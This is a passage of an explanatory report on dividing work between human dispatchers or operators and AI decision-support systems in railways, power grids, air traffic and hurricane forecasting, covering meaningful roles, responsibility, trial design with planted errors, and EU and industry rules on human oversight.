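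On the evening of the fallen tree, the dispatcher might start by using one function to list the affected trains. The dispatcher then decides to protect the last connection to the hospital and uses a second function to calculate the delays if the freight train is diverted. A third function checks whether the platforms are free. Each result is small enough for the dispatcher to question, and the dispatcher's priorities determine the plan.

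But directing the functions takes time. Suppose each one needs 20 seconds of instructions and 20 seconds to read the result. Eight functions would take 5 minutes and 20 seconds of the 7 minutes available, and twelve would take 8 minutes. Dettling and colleagues' indicators include this risk of overload. The railway could let dispatchers start a series of functions with one command, but if they stopped reading the intermediate results, the series would become another black box. Software that works in separate steps may also miss a good plan that it would have found by considering all fourteen trains together.

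Nobody has yet tested the approach in use. Dettling and colleagues present a method for finding suitable functions, and the project team plans to build some of these functions later and evaluate their performance and acceptance.

### Making the purpose visible

With any of these designs, showing the reason for a request can also save time. Suppose the software prompts the dispatcher for a new estimate of the repair time and adds that the current plan fails if the track reopens after 18:30. The dispatcher then knows to ask the crew leader whether the track will reopen by 18:30, and "not before seven" is a good enough answer. Without the reason, the dispatcher might spend another minute trying to get an exact time.

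The software should also show its objective. In *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, Schrills and Franke (2026) argue that a person's priorities and an AI's objective can differ but shouldn't conflict on the main aims. If the software minimises total delay while the dispatcher wants to protect the last connection of the evening, its evidence will keep counting against the dispatcher's plans. A dispatcher who can see the objective will understand why, and may be able to change that objective. Schrills and Franke offer this as a framework for designers and leave its validation to later research.

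In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues describe four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of mistake the AI was likely to make, or making sure that borderline cases were graded fairly. When asked what they needed, they listed a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution, and contact with colleagues and the AI. The workshops were small, but they suggest that people find checking more worthwhile when they can see where they are needed.

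The software can also provide the timely feedback that Mussi and colleagues consider necessary for motivation. At the end of the shift, it could show the dispatcher when the track reopened, which connections held and how the delays compared with the forecast. It should also show what the dispatcher knew at 17:17, because a sensible plan can still turn out badly, for example if a saw breaks.

Giving the dispatcher a reason for every confirmation helps only if the dispatcher's answers sometimes change a plan. If they never do, the dispatcher will eventually notice. The railway can count how often the answers to each question change a plan and remove the questions that have no effect.

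### Changing the support to fit the deadline

Several of these designs fail mainly because they take too long, so a railway might vary the support according to the time available. A dispatcher with half an hour to decide could build a plan and test it against the evidence, but with three minutes left, the software could show a complete recommendation. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested a related idea, in which software learned from recorded decisions what kind of support to give. The software consistently made people's decisions more accurate but improved their learning only in some cases.

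Varying the support by deadline could have a similar drawback, because dispatchers would practise planning only when they had plenty of time. The railway could have them replay urgent disruptions in a simulator with the recommendations switched off.

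## Choosing when performance and meaningfulness conflict

Better support can reduce the conflict between performance and meaningfulness, but some of it may remain. Suppose the invented railway has tried every design it can afford, and the division of work its dispatchers value most still produces more wrong plans than another division would. The number of extra wrong plans the railway should accept depends on why it wants the work to be meaningful.

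### Three reasons to give up some performance

One reason to make work meaningful is safety. Mussi and colleagues hope that operators in a meaningful role will stay skilled and attentive, and so make fewer mistakes. If meaningful work matters only because it prevents mistakes, a railway has no reason to sacrifice anything for it when it doesn't prevent them.

Fairness is a separate reason to give people meaningful work. People spend much of their lives at work, and an employer arguably owes them more than eight hours of clicking "approve", even if a better job wouldn't prevent any accidents.

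The remaining reason is that some decisions should belong to a person who can explain and defend them. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, separates three questions that people tend to confuse. Accountability is about who deserves the blame, answerability is about who can justify the decision, and attributability is about whose decision it was. His example is Susan, a recruiter who uses software to rank applicants. She picks the final candidate, but she doesn't know how the software weighs experience against other skills or how it treats a commitment to diversity. If she follows its ranking, the choice is less hers than it appears, because it reflects values she never endorsed.

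A dispatcher can be in Susan's position. Software that minimises total delay treats forty hospital workers the same as any other forty passengers. A dispatcher who doesn't know this and approves its plan has decided whose time matters most without thinking about it.

### What practice has to earn

The safety reason is the only one of the three that a railway can check by counting right and wrong plans. In the invented test of 1,000 disruptions, the best simple split gave the AI the 800 routine cases and the dispatcher the 200 unusual ones, which produced 938 right plans. Suppose the railway also gives the dispatcher 200 of the routine cases, to keep the job varied and the dispatcher's skills in use. The dispatcher gets 180 of these right, and the AI would have got 192, so the change results in 12 fewer right plans.

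To earn them back, the dispatcher has to get 12 more of the 200 unusual cases right, which is 6 percentage points. In general:

*points to earn back = routine cases handed over × AI's lead on them (in points) ÷ unusual cases*

The comparison is with the dispatcher's accuracy if they did not handle the extra cases. That accuracy may be lower than today's 85%. The table shows some possibilities.

| Accuracy on unusual cases without the extra work | With the extra work | Change in right plans |
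|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | −12 |
| 79% | 85% | 0 |
| 75% | 85% | +8 |
| 75% | 80% | −2 |

The 6-point drop in the Polish colonoscopy study happens to equal the break-even figure, but the Norwegian trial found no significant loss. The railway would therefore have to measure its own dispatchers' performance over time.

If a wrong plan in an unusual disruption does twice as much harm as one in a routine disruption, dispatchers would need to gain only 3 points. The choice of cases matters even more. Among the routine disruptions there may be 200 where the AI is right 93% of the time and dispatchers 92%. If dispatchers handled them, there would be only two fewer right plans, and dispatchers would have to gain one point to make up the difference.

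Simulator practice puts no real plans at risk. At the earlier invented prices, 200 real cases cost €10,000 in dispatcher time and €24,000 for the 12 extra wrong plans, while 200 replayed cases cost only the dispatcher time, leaving aside the price of the simulator. A railway that cares only about skill should probably buy the simulator. The real cases are worth the extra €24,000 only if they do something a replay can't, such as keeping dispatchers in touch with crews and stations, or giving them a reason to take the work seriously.

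The break-even figure is the same whether dispatchers' practice or their greater engagement keeps accuracy from falling. But only engagement would be a reason to prefer cases that dispatchers find worthwhile over dull ones that teach them as much, and the evidence that meaningfulness improves performance is weak.

### If the AI were better at everything

The calculation so far assumes that the dispatcher handles unusual disruptions better than the AI. Söffker and Shyshova (2025), in *Reliability or ethics*, ask why a person should have the final say when the machine is more reliable. They report a study in which people identified objects in road traffic under time pressure. People working alone made errors in about 22% of cases, compared with about 20% for people checking objects that an AI had already marked and about 11% for the AI alone.

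However, the figures for people and for the AI are not comparable, because the 11% comes from the model's average precision as an object detector, not from the trials. In the trials, people checking the AI's markings corrected it rightly 496 times and wrongly 386 times, out of 3,390 judgments. If that count is right, the AI alone would have been wrong in at least 23% of the judgments, and human checking helped a little. So the study doesn't show that human checking made these decisions worse, but better AI could easily create the situation that Söffker and Shyshova describe.

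Suppose a new version of the railway's software gets 98% of routine cases and 92% of unusual ones right, and nobody can tell in advance which plans it will get wrong. Every case given to the dispatcher now lowers overall accuracy. The only remaining safety reason to do so is to keep someone able to step in when the software is down. Suppose the software is down in 10 of 1,000 disruptions, and regular practice raises the dispatcher's accuracy in those ten from 65% to 85%. That adds two right plans, but giving the dispatcher 200 routine cases for practice now leads to 16 more wrong ones. The practice reduces total harm only if a wrong plan during an outage does at least eight times as much harm as an ordinary one. That may be so on a power grid, if the software tends to fail in the same storms that bring down the lines. It is less likely on the railway, where a simulator would again provide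 practice with less loss of accuracy.

Fairness would still count, but it would not show that dispatchers should keep these particular decisions. At €2,000 each, 16 wrong plans cost €32,000. The railway might treat dispatchers better by spending that money on training them for other work or on shorter night shifts.

Ownership survives best, because accuracy alone can't settle which plan is right. Someone has to decide whether a late freight train matters more than a missed connection. Zeiser describes three ways to keep such judgments with a person: the person understands and endorses the values built into the tool, the person adjusts them, or the tool leaves them out. None of these requires a dispatcher to approve each plan. A manager who sets the priorities in advance and can defend them to passengers may have more ownership of the decisions than a dispatcher who has one minute to read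 the plan.

### Who takes the blame

A railway might keep the dispatcher's approval anyway, so that it has somebody to hold responsible. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *What's my role?*, warn that an operator in this position can become a "liability sink", absorbing the blame for AI outputs that they did not create and may not understand. Dettling and colleagues describe the same mismatch in control rooms, where people remain responsible for key decisions that they may no longer be able to understand, influence or justify.

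Ryan and colleagues distinguish four kinds of responsibility, which helps show why the dispatcher's position is unfair. Suppose the dispatcher approves the AI's plan at 17:16, the repair takes longer than the software assumed, and two full trains are stuck for three hours. The dispatcher had role responsibility, because approving plans was part of the job, and causal responsibility, because the approval contributed to the delay. Legal responsibility depends on the rules that apply. But moral blame is hard to justify if the dispatcher had no time to find the fault or build another plan. The managers who chose this arrangement and the developers who set the software's assumptions also contributed to the delay, and they had months to consider their decisions.

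The philosopher Munch, whom Ryan and colleagues discuss, points out that a gap in responsibility can be good because it spares individuals from unfair blame, and because handing decisions to an AI can relieve people of a burden. Ryan and colleagues reply that an organisation should still try to close such gaps, because unclear duties expose people to unfair blame and because it can't learn from an accident without knowing who was meant to do what. This is a convincing argument for clear duties, but it doesn't show that somebody must be to blame for every bad outcome. Ryan and colleagues also favour a culture in which people can report mistakes without fear.

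To find these mismatches before an accident, Waterson, Baber and colleagues (2025), in *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, propose adding two things to the list of allocated functions. Decision points are where someone has a choice of action, and responsibility points are where someone identifies the consequences of their decisions. Applied to Allocation A, where the AI makes the plans, the analysis might look like this:

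| Decision point | Who chooses | Can they see the consequences when they choose? |
|---|---|---|
| What the software minimises | Managers and developers | Yes, if they test it on past disruptions |
| How many dispatchers work the shift | Managers | Yes, from simulator tests |
| Whether to enter the news about the saw | Dispatcher | Partly, if the software shows what it assumes |
| Whether to approve the plan | Dispatcher | Hardly, with a minute left |

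The dispatcher has to approve the decision but lacks the time and the real alternative needed to take proper responsibility for it. The railway should either provide both or remove the approval and make the managers openly answerable for the software, rather than keep the approval as a formality.

Baber, Salmon and Waterson (2026), in *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems*, hold that nobody can give responsibility to an AI system, so organisations have to design human oversight into the work around it. This creates new tasks. In their road maintenance example, highway engineers might need someone to work with the AI and confirm its schedule. Such a role can become a liability sink if the person can't check the schedule.

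Ownership is also a burden, and it can conflict with fairness. Under Allocation B, dispatchers build the plans themselves and can explain their choices, so there is more reason to blame them for a bad plan. Some dispatchers will want that authority. Others may reasonably ask for better pay, or for a rule that protects them when a sensible plan turns out badly.

### Hurricane forecasts in 2026

Weather forecasters already work with an AI that outperforms them at a central part of their job. In WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compares Google DeepMind's model with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. Through September 6, the model predicted storms' paths more accurately, by as much as 30% five days ahead, and was about as accurate on storm strength. The model had also predicted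 paths better at most forecast lengths the year before.

People still issue the forecast, after seeing the AI's output. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the center has used AI models since June 2025, and its specialists decide which models best capture a storm and blend them. The official track is therefore less accurate than one of the forecasts it draws on, the same pattern as in the meta-analysis of human-AI combinations.

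The center deliberately accepts part of the loss. A model's track can swing back and forth every 6 or 12 hours, and officials can't order an evacuation in the morning and cancel it in the afternoon. Forecasters therefore move the official track gradually until they are sure that a shift is a trend. When Hurricane Lowell passed close to the Hawaiian island of Kauai in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its track jumped around erratically while the official forecast moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

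The specialists also do work that track error doesn't measure. Dan Brown, the center's head of operations, told AFP that an algorithm doesn't examine live aircraft and satellite data to work out the storm's current structure. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that DeepMind's model best predicted the path of Hurricane Isaias in October, but that the center's blended forecast better predicted its strength. The center's director, Michael Brennan, says that forecasters also translate the forecast into the hazards people will face.

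Brown concludes that the specialist is now "more important than ever", but he runs the department that employs the specialists, and some of their advantages may not last. Software could smooth its own tracks. The center already has a program that automatically blends the best models and corrects their biases, and as of early September its forecasts of storm strength had been outstanding that year. Answering for a warning would be harder to automate, but it has also become harder for forecasters, who can defend trusting the AI by its record but can't explain why it predicted a particular track. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that this makes meteorologists "a little uncomfortable".

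The hurricane center's example can help the railway decide what to measure. If the center judged its forecasters only by track error, it would have a case for removing them. Similarly, a train plan that changes every three minutes might slightly reduce the calculated delay while sending passengers from platform to platform. The railway should take that disruption into account before concluding that the dispatcher's steadier plan is worse. None of these reports covers how meaningful the forecasters find their work, and the case for their role is based on what the public needs from a forecast.

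### Objections and replies

Passengers' safety outranks operators' satisfaction where the two really conflict. More enjoyable work for grid engineers could not justify a higher risk of blackouts in a hospital. But the conflict is often about something smaller than safety. On the invented railway, 12 wrong plans mean late trains, not collisions. Railways already accept some inconvenience to passengers for the sake of staff, for instance when a train waits because its driver is due a break. A railway also has to test whether the more meaningful role is less safe, rather than assume that it is.

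Another objection is that work kept only for the worker's sake may feel pointless. If the dispatchers learn that the AI would have handled their 200 routine cases better, and that the railway left them these cases to cheer them up, they might find this more demeaning than monitoring. The best reply is to give the work a real purpose and tell the dispatchers what it is. Dispatchers who take routine cases to stay ready for unusual ones can see the point of the work, as can pilots who sometimes land by hand. If the practice doesn't make them any readier, the objection is right, and the railway should look for meaningful work among the functions that still need a person.

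People also differ in what they find meaningful. One dispatcher might love building plans, while another prefers the phone calls and would rather leave planning to the software. This counts against a single ideal role, but meaningfulness is still a useful criterion. In Hackman and Oldham's data, even the employees with the weakest desire for growth tended to find varied work more meaningful. A railway can also give dispatchers some choice, as long as the next shift knows who is doing what.

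Finally, automating a task fully and giving people a different job may be better than giving them a poor shared role. Mussi and colleagues describe a railway system that detects problems, decides and acts by itself. Its supervisors review how it performs and adjust its priorities and delay thresholds. A supervisor might study why the last connection to the hospital failed three times in a month, and then change the rule. This is probably a better job than approving forty plans a night, because the supervisor does a whole piece of work and can see the result.

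The alternative has to be a real job, though. If twelve dispatchers approve plans today and the new system needs only four supervisors, the comparison must include the other eight dispatchers. The railway also needs people who can run the trains when the system fails, and supervisors who usually review statistics may not be able to. If the railway can solve both problems, it should prefer full automation to Allocation A.

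### A weighted score or a minimum first

Suppose the railway has tested its three allocations in a simulator and asked dispatchers to rate each role. All the figures are invented.

| Allocation | Right plans per 1,000 | Rating of the role (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| A: the AI plans, the dispatcher approves | 923 | 2 |
| B: the dispatcher plans, the AI gives evidence | 905 | 6 |
| C: the dispatcher directs small AI functions | 920 | 5 |

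A weighted score needs an exchange rate, such as how many right plans one point on the role rating is worth. Allocation A scores highest if a point is worth less than one plan, Allocation C if it is worth between one and 15, and Allocation B if it is worth more than 15. Managers who cannot agree on an exact rate may still agree that it lies between one and 15, which is enough to choose Allocation C.

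The drawback is that a good enough role can outweigh any number of errors. At 20 plans per point, the railway would choose Allocation B, even though the AI alone gets 908 right. That may be tolerable when an error means a late train, but using the same formula on a power grid would mean accepting blackouts in exchange for better jobs.

The alternative is to set a minimum for safety or performance first, then choose the best role among the allocations that pass. With a minimum of 908, Allocations A and C pass, and the railway chooses C. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function*, use a similar order for teams of people and autonomous agents. They argue that the most capable team member is not always the best choice for a function, because the others may not trust it. The team can then pick the next most suitable member,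 if that member also stays within moral, ethical and legal limits. So far they have explored the idea in a simulated maze with four software agents.

Setting a minimum still requires a value judgment about how high it should be. If the railway requires only the 890 right plans that dispatchers achieve today without AI, Allocation B passes and is chosen. Passengers then face 18 more wrong plans than under Allocation A. If the railway requires 922, only Allocation A passes, and the role ratings make no difference. As the minimum gets stricter, the meaning-based criterion comes closer to being a tie-breaker.

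A good role can also miss the minimum by chance. If the railway repeated the test on another 1,000 disruptions, each total would typically change by about nine plans through chance alone, so Allocation B's 905 is no real evidence that it falls short of 908. The railway could decide in advance how large a shortfall it would tolerate, then test enough cases to rule out a larger one, as the Swedish mammography trial did for missed cancers.

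Zinsli and colleagues' method sets a minimum for the human role, so high performance can't make up for a psychologically unacceptable one. This minimum can be combined with the one for performance. If the railway also required a role rating of at least 4, only Allocation C would pass both. If no allocation passed, the railway would have to redesign the allocations, automate the function completely or go on without the AI.

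When errors can kill people, the safety minimum should come first, and no role rating should lower it. Above that minimum, a weighted score is reasonable because the railway is weighing delays and costs against the quality of a job, as employers routinely do.

### Letting operators take part in the choice

Operators can help to choose an allocation as well as rate it. *Psychological Effects of the Allocation Process in Human–Robot Interaction* (Tausch, Kluge and Adolph, 2020) even suggests that workers divide the tasks themselves while they work. In its example, a worker builds electrical switchgear beside a robot. Some tasks need the robot because the parts are too heavy, others need the worker's fingers, and either can do the rest. The worker gives the robot tasks when their hands get tired and takes one back if the robot does it badly. If the worker gives no instruction, the robot eventually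 starts a task by itself.

Tausch and colleagues expect this to support autonomy, satisfaction and cooperation, and to preserve qualifications. They present their model as hypothetical, since few studies have looked at how the allocation process affects people. The idea also suits a workshop better than an emergency, since a dispatcher at 17:11 has no time to negotiate over who does what. At the start of a quiet shift, however, dispatchers could pick which routine cases to handle themselves, within a range the railway has tested. This would also accommodate their different preferences.

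Dispatchers should not set the safety minimum alone. They have jobs to protect, and they may overrate their own plans, as the students did when they relied too little on an aid that was better than they were. Managers also have interests, such as lower staff costs. Passengers bear the delays and usually have no say. Baber, Waterson and colleagues suggest treating an allocation as a kind of contract between whoever performs a function and the people it affects. For the railway, this could mean agreeing on the minimum with passenger representatives and the freight companies, publishing it, and then letting the dispatchers choose among the allocations that meet it. Future dispatchers can't take part in this choice, so the railway should repeat it when the staff or the software has changed.

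## Testing an allocation with operators and checking it against the rules

A railway needs a trial to find out how many correct plans each allocation produces and how dispatchers rate the role. Working dispatchers should take part, because students have no professional skills to lose. The trial should last months, because boredom, overreliance and loss of skill take time to develop.

### Normal days, bad days and days without AI

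The trial would take place in a simulator, where a wrong plan delays nobody. Some simulated shifts should be quiet, because that is when attention lapses. Others should include a fallen tree, two disruptions at once, or a storm during which the software fails. An actor can play the crew leader who rings about the broken saw, because without such calls the dispatcher would lose one of their real advantages over the software. Deadlines should be as tight as in real operations.

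Dispatchers could first try all three allocations in random order, so that the railway can rule out any that clearly fail. The longer trial needs separate groups, since months of building plans under Allocation B would affect how a dispatcher judges the AI's plans under Allocation A.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of AI assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use it. The paper proposes a design in which some people always have the AI, some never have it, some start using it at different times, and some lose it at different times. The table shows invented results for the railway in month six.

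| Dispatchers' experience with the AI | Right plans in month six |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 89% |
| Have just received it | 94% |
| Have had it from the start | 92% |
| Had it from the start and have just lost it | 85% |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, which the railway can calculate from these figures:

- The immediate effect is what the AI adds when people first get it: 94 − 89 = +5 points.
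- The habituation effect is what changes as people get used to it: 92 − 94 = −2 points.
- The global effect is the sum of these two, or the difference between always and never having the AI: 92 − 89 = +3 points.
- The skilling effect is how people who have just lost the AI compare with people who never had it: 85 − 89 = −4 points.

A one-day trial would have shown only the 5-point gain. A six-month trial that only compared dispatchers with and without AI would have shown the 3-point gain but not the loss of skill.

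The method assumes that the software stays the same, so the railway can't update it during the trial. It also assumes that one dispatcher's use of the AI doesn't affect another's decisions. Dispatchers in the same room talk to each other, so assigning whole control rooms to each group would be safer. That takes many control rooms, and the design already needs more people than a simple comparison does to measure the global effect equally well. A small railway might therefore follow only its preferred allocation for the full six months.

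### Why the railway has to plant errors

The invented railway's AI gets about 9% of its plans wrong, so 200 simulated disruptions would contain about 18 bad plans. A better AI would produce too few bad plans for a useful test. If it got 1% of plans wrong, 200 disruptions would contain two bad plans on average, and the chance of there being none would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The railway would need 299 disruptions for a 95% chance of at least one bad plan. If a dispatcher were shown only two bad plans, their detection rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

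The railway therefore has to plant errors. If it plants 20 and a dispatcher catches 15, the detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%. Testing more dispatchers would give a more precise average.

The best errors to plant are ones the AI has made, such as sending a freight train to a siding that is too short. Obvious mistakes would make dispatchers look better at catching errors than they are. The railway should also include some good plans that look odd, or dispatchers could score well by rejecting everything unusual.

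Planting many errors is also a problem because people who see a bad plan every hour will check more carefully than people who see one a month. So the railway should also run a version in which each dispatcher gets a long series of good plans and then one bad one, at an unpredictable time. Sixty dispatchers would provide 60 such tests. The dispatchers should know that the software can make mistakes, as they would in real service.

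The railway then has to adjust the results to the AI's real error rate. Let *p* be that rate, *c* the share of bad plans that dispatchers replace with good ones, and *s* the share of good plans that they spoil:

*share of right plans = (1 − p) × (1 − s) + p × c*

Suppose the AI errs in 1% of plans, and dispatchers correct 75% of the bad plans but spoil 1% of the good ones. Then 98.8% of the final plans are right, slightly below the 99% the AI achieves alone. To improve on the AI, dispatchers would have to spoil fewer than about eight in every 1,000 good plans. A trial that counted only the errors they caught would not show this loss. The formula also counts both kinds of error equally, which would be wrong for a power grid.

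### What to measure and what to change

| Measure | Result that calls for a change | Step to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| Right plans, by kind of disruption | The dispatcher and the AI together do worse than the AI alone | Dividing the cases |
| Time left before the last time to decide | Dispatchers often run out of time | Checking whether a person can do the remaining job |
| Planted errors caught, good plans spoiled | Dispatchers accept or reject plans for poor reasons | Designing the AI's support |
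| Workload at the busiest moments | Dispatchers skip calls or checks | Deciding how many functions one person gets |
| Situation awareness | Dispatchers can't say where the trains are | Deciding who predicts conflicts |
| Skill without AI | Results fall over the months | Setting the amount of practice |
| Role ratings | Ratings are low or falling | Designing the human role |

To measure situation awareness, the researchers can pause the simulator, blank the screens and ask dispatchers where the trains are and what will happen next. Dispatchers can report their workload in a short questionnaire right after a disruption, before they forget how busy it was.

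*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) divides failures of human oversight into five groups: those of the machine, the workflow, the interface or the person, and those caused by outside pressures such as unsuitable workplace rules. If a dispatcher approves a bad plan, the railway should find out whether they failed to see the fault, lacked the time to act on it or didn't dare to reject the plan, because more training won't help someone who saw the fault too late to act.

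### Simulators that others can use

Researchers can use three open-source simulators for such work: Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic. According to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, CORDIS's official summary of AI4REALNET's progress, the project has added new scenarios and measures to all three. The project's evaluation plan contains 12 scenarios and 62 measures, and its software can simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures. The project plans to use the InteractiveAI platform to assess operators' workload, trust and experience with the AI.

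*Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026) describes Flatland as a simulation in which time advances in steps and trains occupy cells of track, where they can block each other permanently. This is enough detail to compare thousands of plans with little computation. A trial of the dispatcher's job would also need to include telephone calls, station staff and uncertain repair times.

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator in which qualified air traffic controllers can watch an AI at work, question it, intervene and replay what happened. A replay function would also help the railway's dispatchers explain why they missed an error.

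### What trials with operators have found

The AI4REALNET project, which produced the meaning-based criterion, plans to evaluate its systems in two campaigns, according to its *Evaluation and test protocols*. The project runs until March 2027. The CORDIS summary, which covers work up to September 2025, describes test methods and software but includes no results from operators.

CODA, an air traffic control project, tested a system that predicts controllers' mental state and adapts the automation to it. In an exercise with controllers, the project reported improvements in workload, stress and fatigue, and controllers responded well to how the system allocated tasks. These results are encouraging for allocations that change during a shift. But the system is at an early stage, and less stress doesn't show that controllers catch more errors.

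*Managing the unexpected* (2025) divided 92 people equally among four levels of support, one of which included AI advice, in a simulated chemical plant. Comparing several kinds of support helps separate the effect of the AI from that of better alarms or on-screen procedures. However, the participants were 25 years old on average, and only some knew control-room work. With 23 people in each group, a comparison between two groups would reliably detect only a large difference, of more than about 0.8 standard deviations.

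*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a British project in which air traffic instructors graded two AI controllers on the simulator exercises that trainees take at the end of a basic course. After revisions, one of them, Hawk, reached a satisfactory standard in controlling, planning and coordination, but not in safety. In one assessment, Hawk kept all aircraft far enough apart, so a count of near misses would have shown no faults, but the assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six occasions on which Hawk had not ensured that aircraft would stay apart.

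The study tested AI working alone, so it can't show how controllers would perform with it, but it does illustrate why experts should judge the decisions in a trial as well as the outcomes. In a separate check, at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, reasonably good but low enough that a railway should not rely on one assessor.

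At least one grid operator already uses GridOptions, which Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call the first AI-based decision-support tool in a grid operator's control room. It offers several plans for relieving an overloaded line and uses evaluative AI, as Allocation B does. Its use shows that the approach is practical enough for a real control room, but not whether it improves decisions.

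### What the rules cover

None of the rules and guides most relevant to these settings requires a role that operators find meaningful, though the two ergonomics standards come closest.

| Rule or guide | Ability to do the work | Oversight of the machine | Meaningful role |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUREG-0711 (US nuclear plants) | Yes | Yes | No |
| EASA's AI guidance (European aviation) | Yes | Yes | No |
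| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Only for overseeing the AI | Yes | No |
| ISO 6385 and EN 614-2 (ergonomics) | Yes | Not the main subject | Covers features that support one |

NUREG-0711, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide for reviewing the human side of a plant's design, covers function allocation in the most detail. Applicants must justify each allocation by showing that it uses human strengths and avoids human limitations. They must also account for people's responsibility to monitor automatic functions and take over when these fail, and describe the overall role this creates. Before approval, crews test the complete design in a simulator, and the tests measure plant performance, crew performance, situation awareness and workload. The railway could use much of this as a model for its trial, but it would have to add the role ratings.

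The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how it shares work and authority with people. In its 2024 guidance, level 1 covers AI that assists a person, level 2 covers teams of people and AI, and level 3 covers advanced automation. Allocations A and B would both fall under level 1 because the AI only supports a decision that a person makes, so the classification can't show which one leaves that person with the better job. The guidance does require applicants to assess the risk of deskilling and reduce it through training. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications for levels 1 and 2.

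### Does Article 14 reach the control room?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

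How the article reaches the three settings differs:

- **Power grids:** Article 14 can apply directly, because Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity.
- **Railways:** Annex III covers road traffic but not rail. For AI in rail products under Annex I, Article 14 takes effect only through rail law, because the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain new rail rules.
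- **Air traffic:** The same indirect route applies, through aviation law.

Whether Article 14 applies to a grid company's AI tool depends largely on whether the tool counts as a safety component. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, summarises the Commission's draft guidelines. Under the draft, AI that detects anomalies to monitor grid stability counts as a safety component, but AI that forecasts demand to optimise the grid does not if other systems handle safety. The company's government must also have designated it as a critical entity. A tool that recommends remedies for overloaded lines falls between these examples. The draft is not binding and predates the 2026 regulation, which also counts a component as safety-related if its failure would endanger health and safety. A grid company would be wise to prepare for Article 14 unless it gets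 clear advice that the article doesn't apply.

The invented railway's rescheduling software probably falls outside Article 14, because a bad plan only delays passengers. The European Union's definition of safety components also excludes systems used only for service efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

Even where Article 14 applies, it doesn't determine which allocation to choose. Chiodo and colleagues criticise it for treating human involvement too simply. They distinguish between a person who can only stop the machine or let it continue, one who makes a choice at the end, and one who works with the machine throughout. Allocation A is the first of these arrangements. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so although A's "reject" button may appear to satisfy it, a trial in which operators missed most of the planted errors would be strong evidence that the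 button was not enough.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that oversight of AI in air traffic control may fail because controllers are too busy or because they and their supervisor don't know who is responsible for what. A trial should therefore include the supervisor. Mussi and colleagues note that regulations increasingly require adequate oversight, but that it is still unclear how far people can provide it.

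### Standards for the task itself

The ergonomics standards cover the quality of the job in more detail. ISO 6385, an international standard for designing work systems, recommends tasks that use a suitable variety of skills, form a whole piece of work and make a significant contribution that the worker can understand. It also recommends giving workers some say over their priorities, pace and methods, as well as useful feedback and opportunities to learn. EN 614-2, a European machinery standard, has similar principles for operators' tasks.

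These recommendations cover all five features of the Job Characteristics Model, and Allocation A would do badly on most of them. But they concern the features of a job, so a designer could follow them without asking dispatchers whether they found the work worthwhile. Such standards are also generally voluntary, and EN 614-2 is about machines rather than traffic software.

EU employers do have one binding duty that bears on Allocation A. The 1989 framework directive on safety and health at work requires them to adapt work to the individual, with the aim of "alleviating monotonous work and work at a predetermined work-rate". Approving one plan after another at the software's pace fits both descriptions. But the directive's purpose is to protect workers' health, and a railway might try to comply by giving dispatchers longer breaks or rotating them between desks, while the AI kept making the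 plans.
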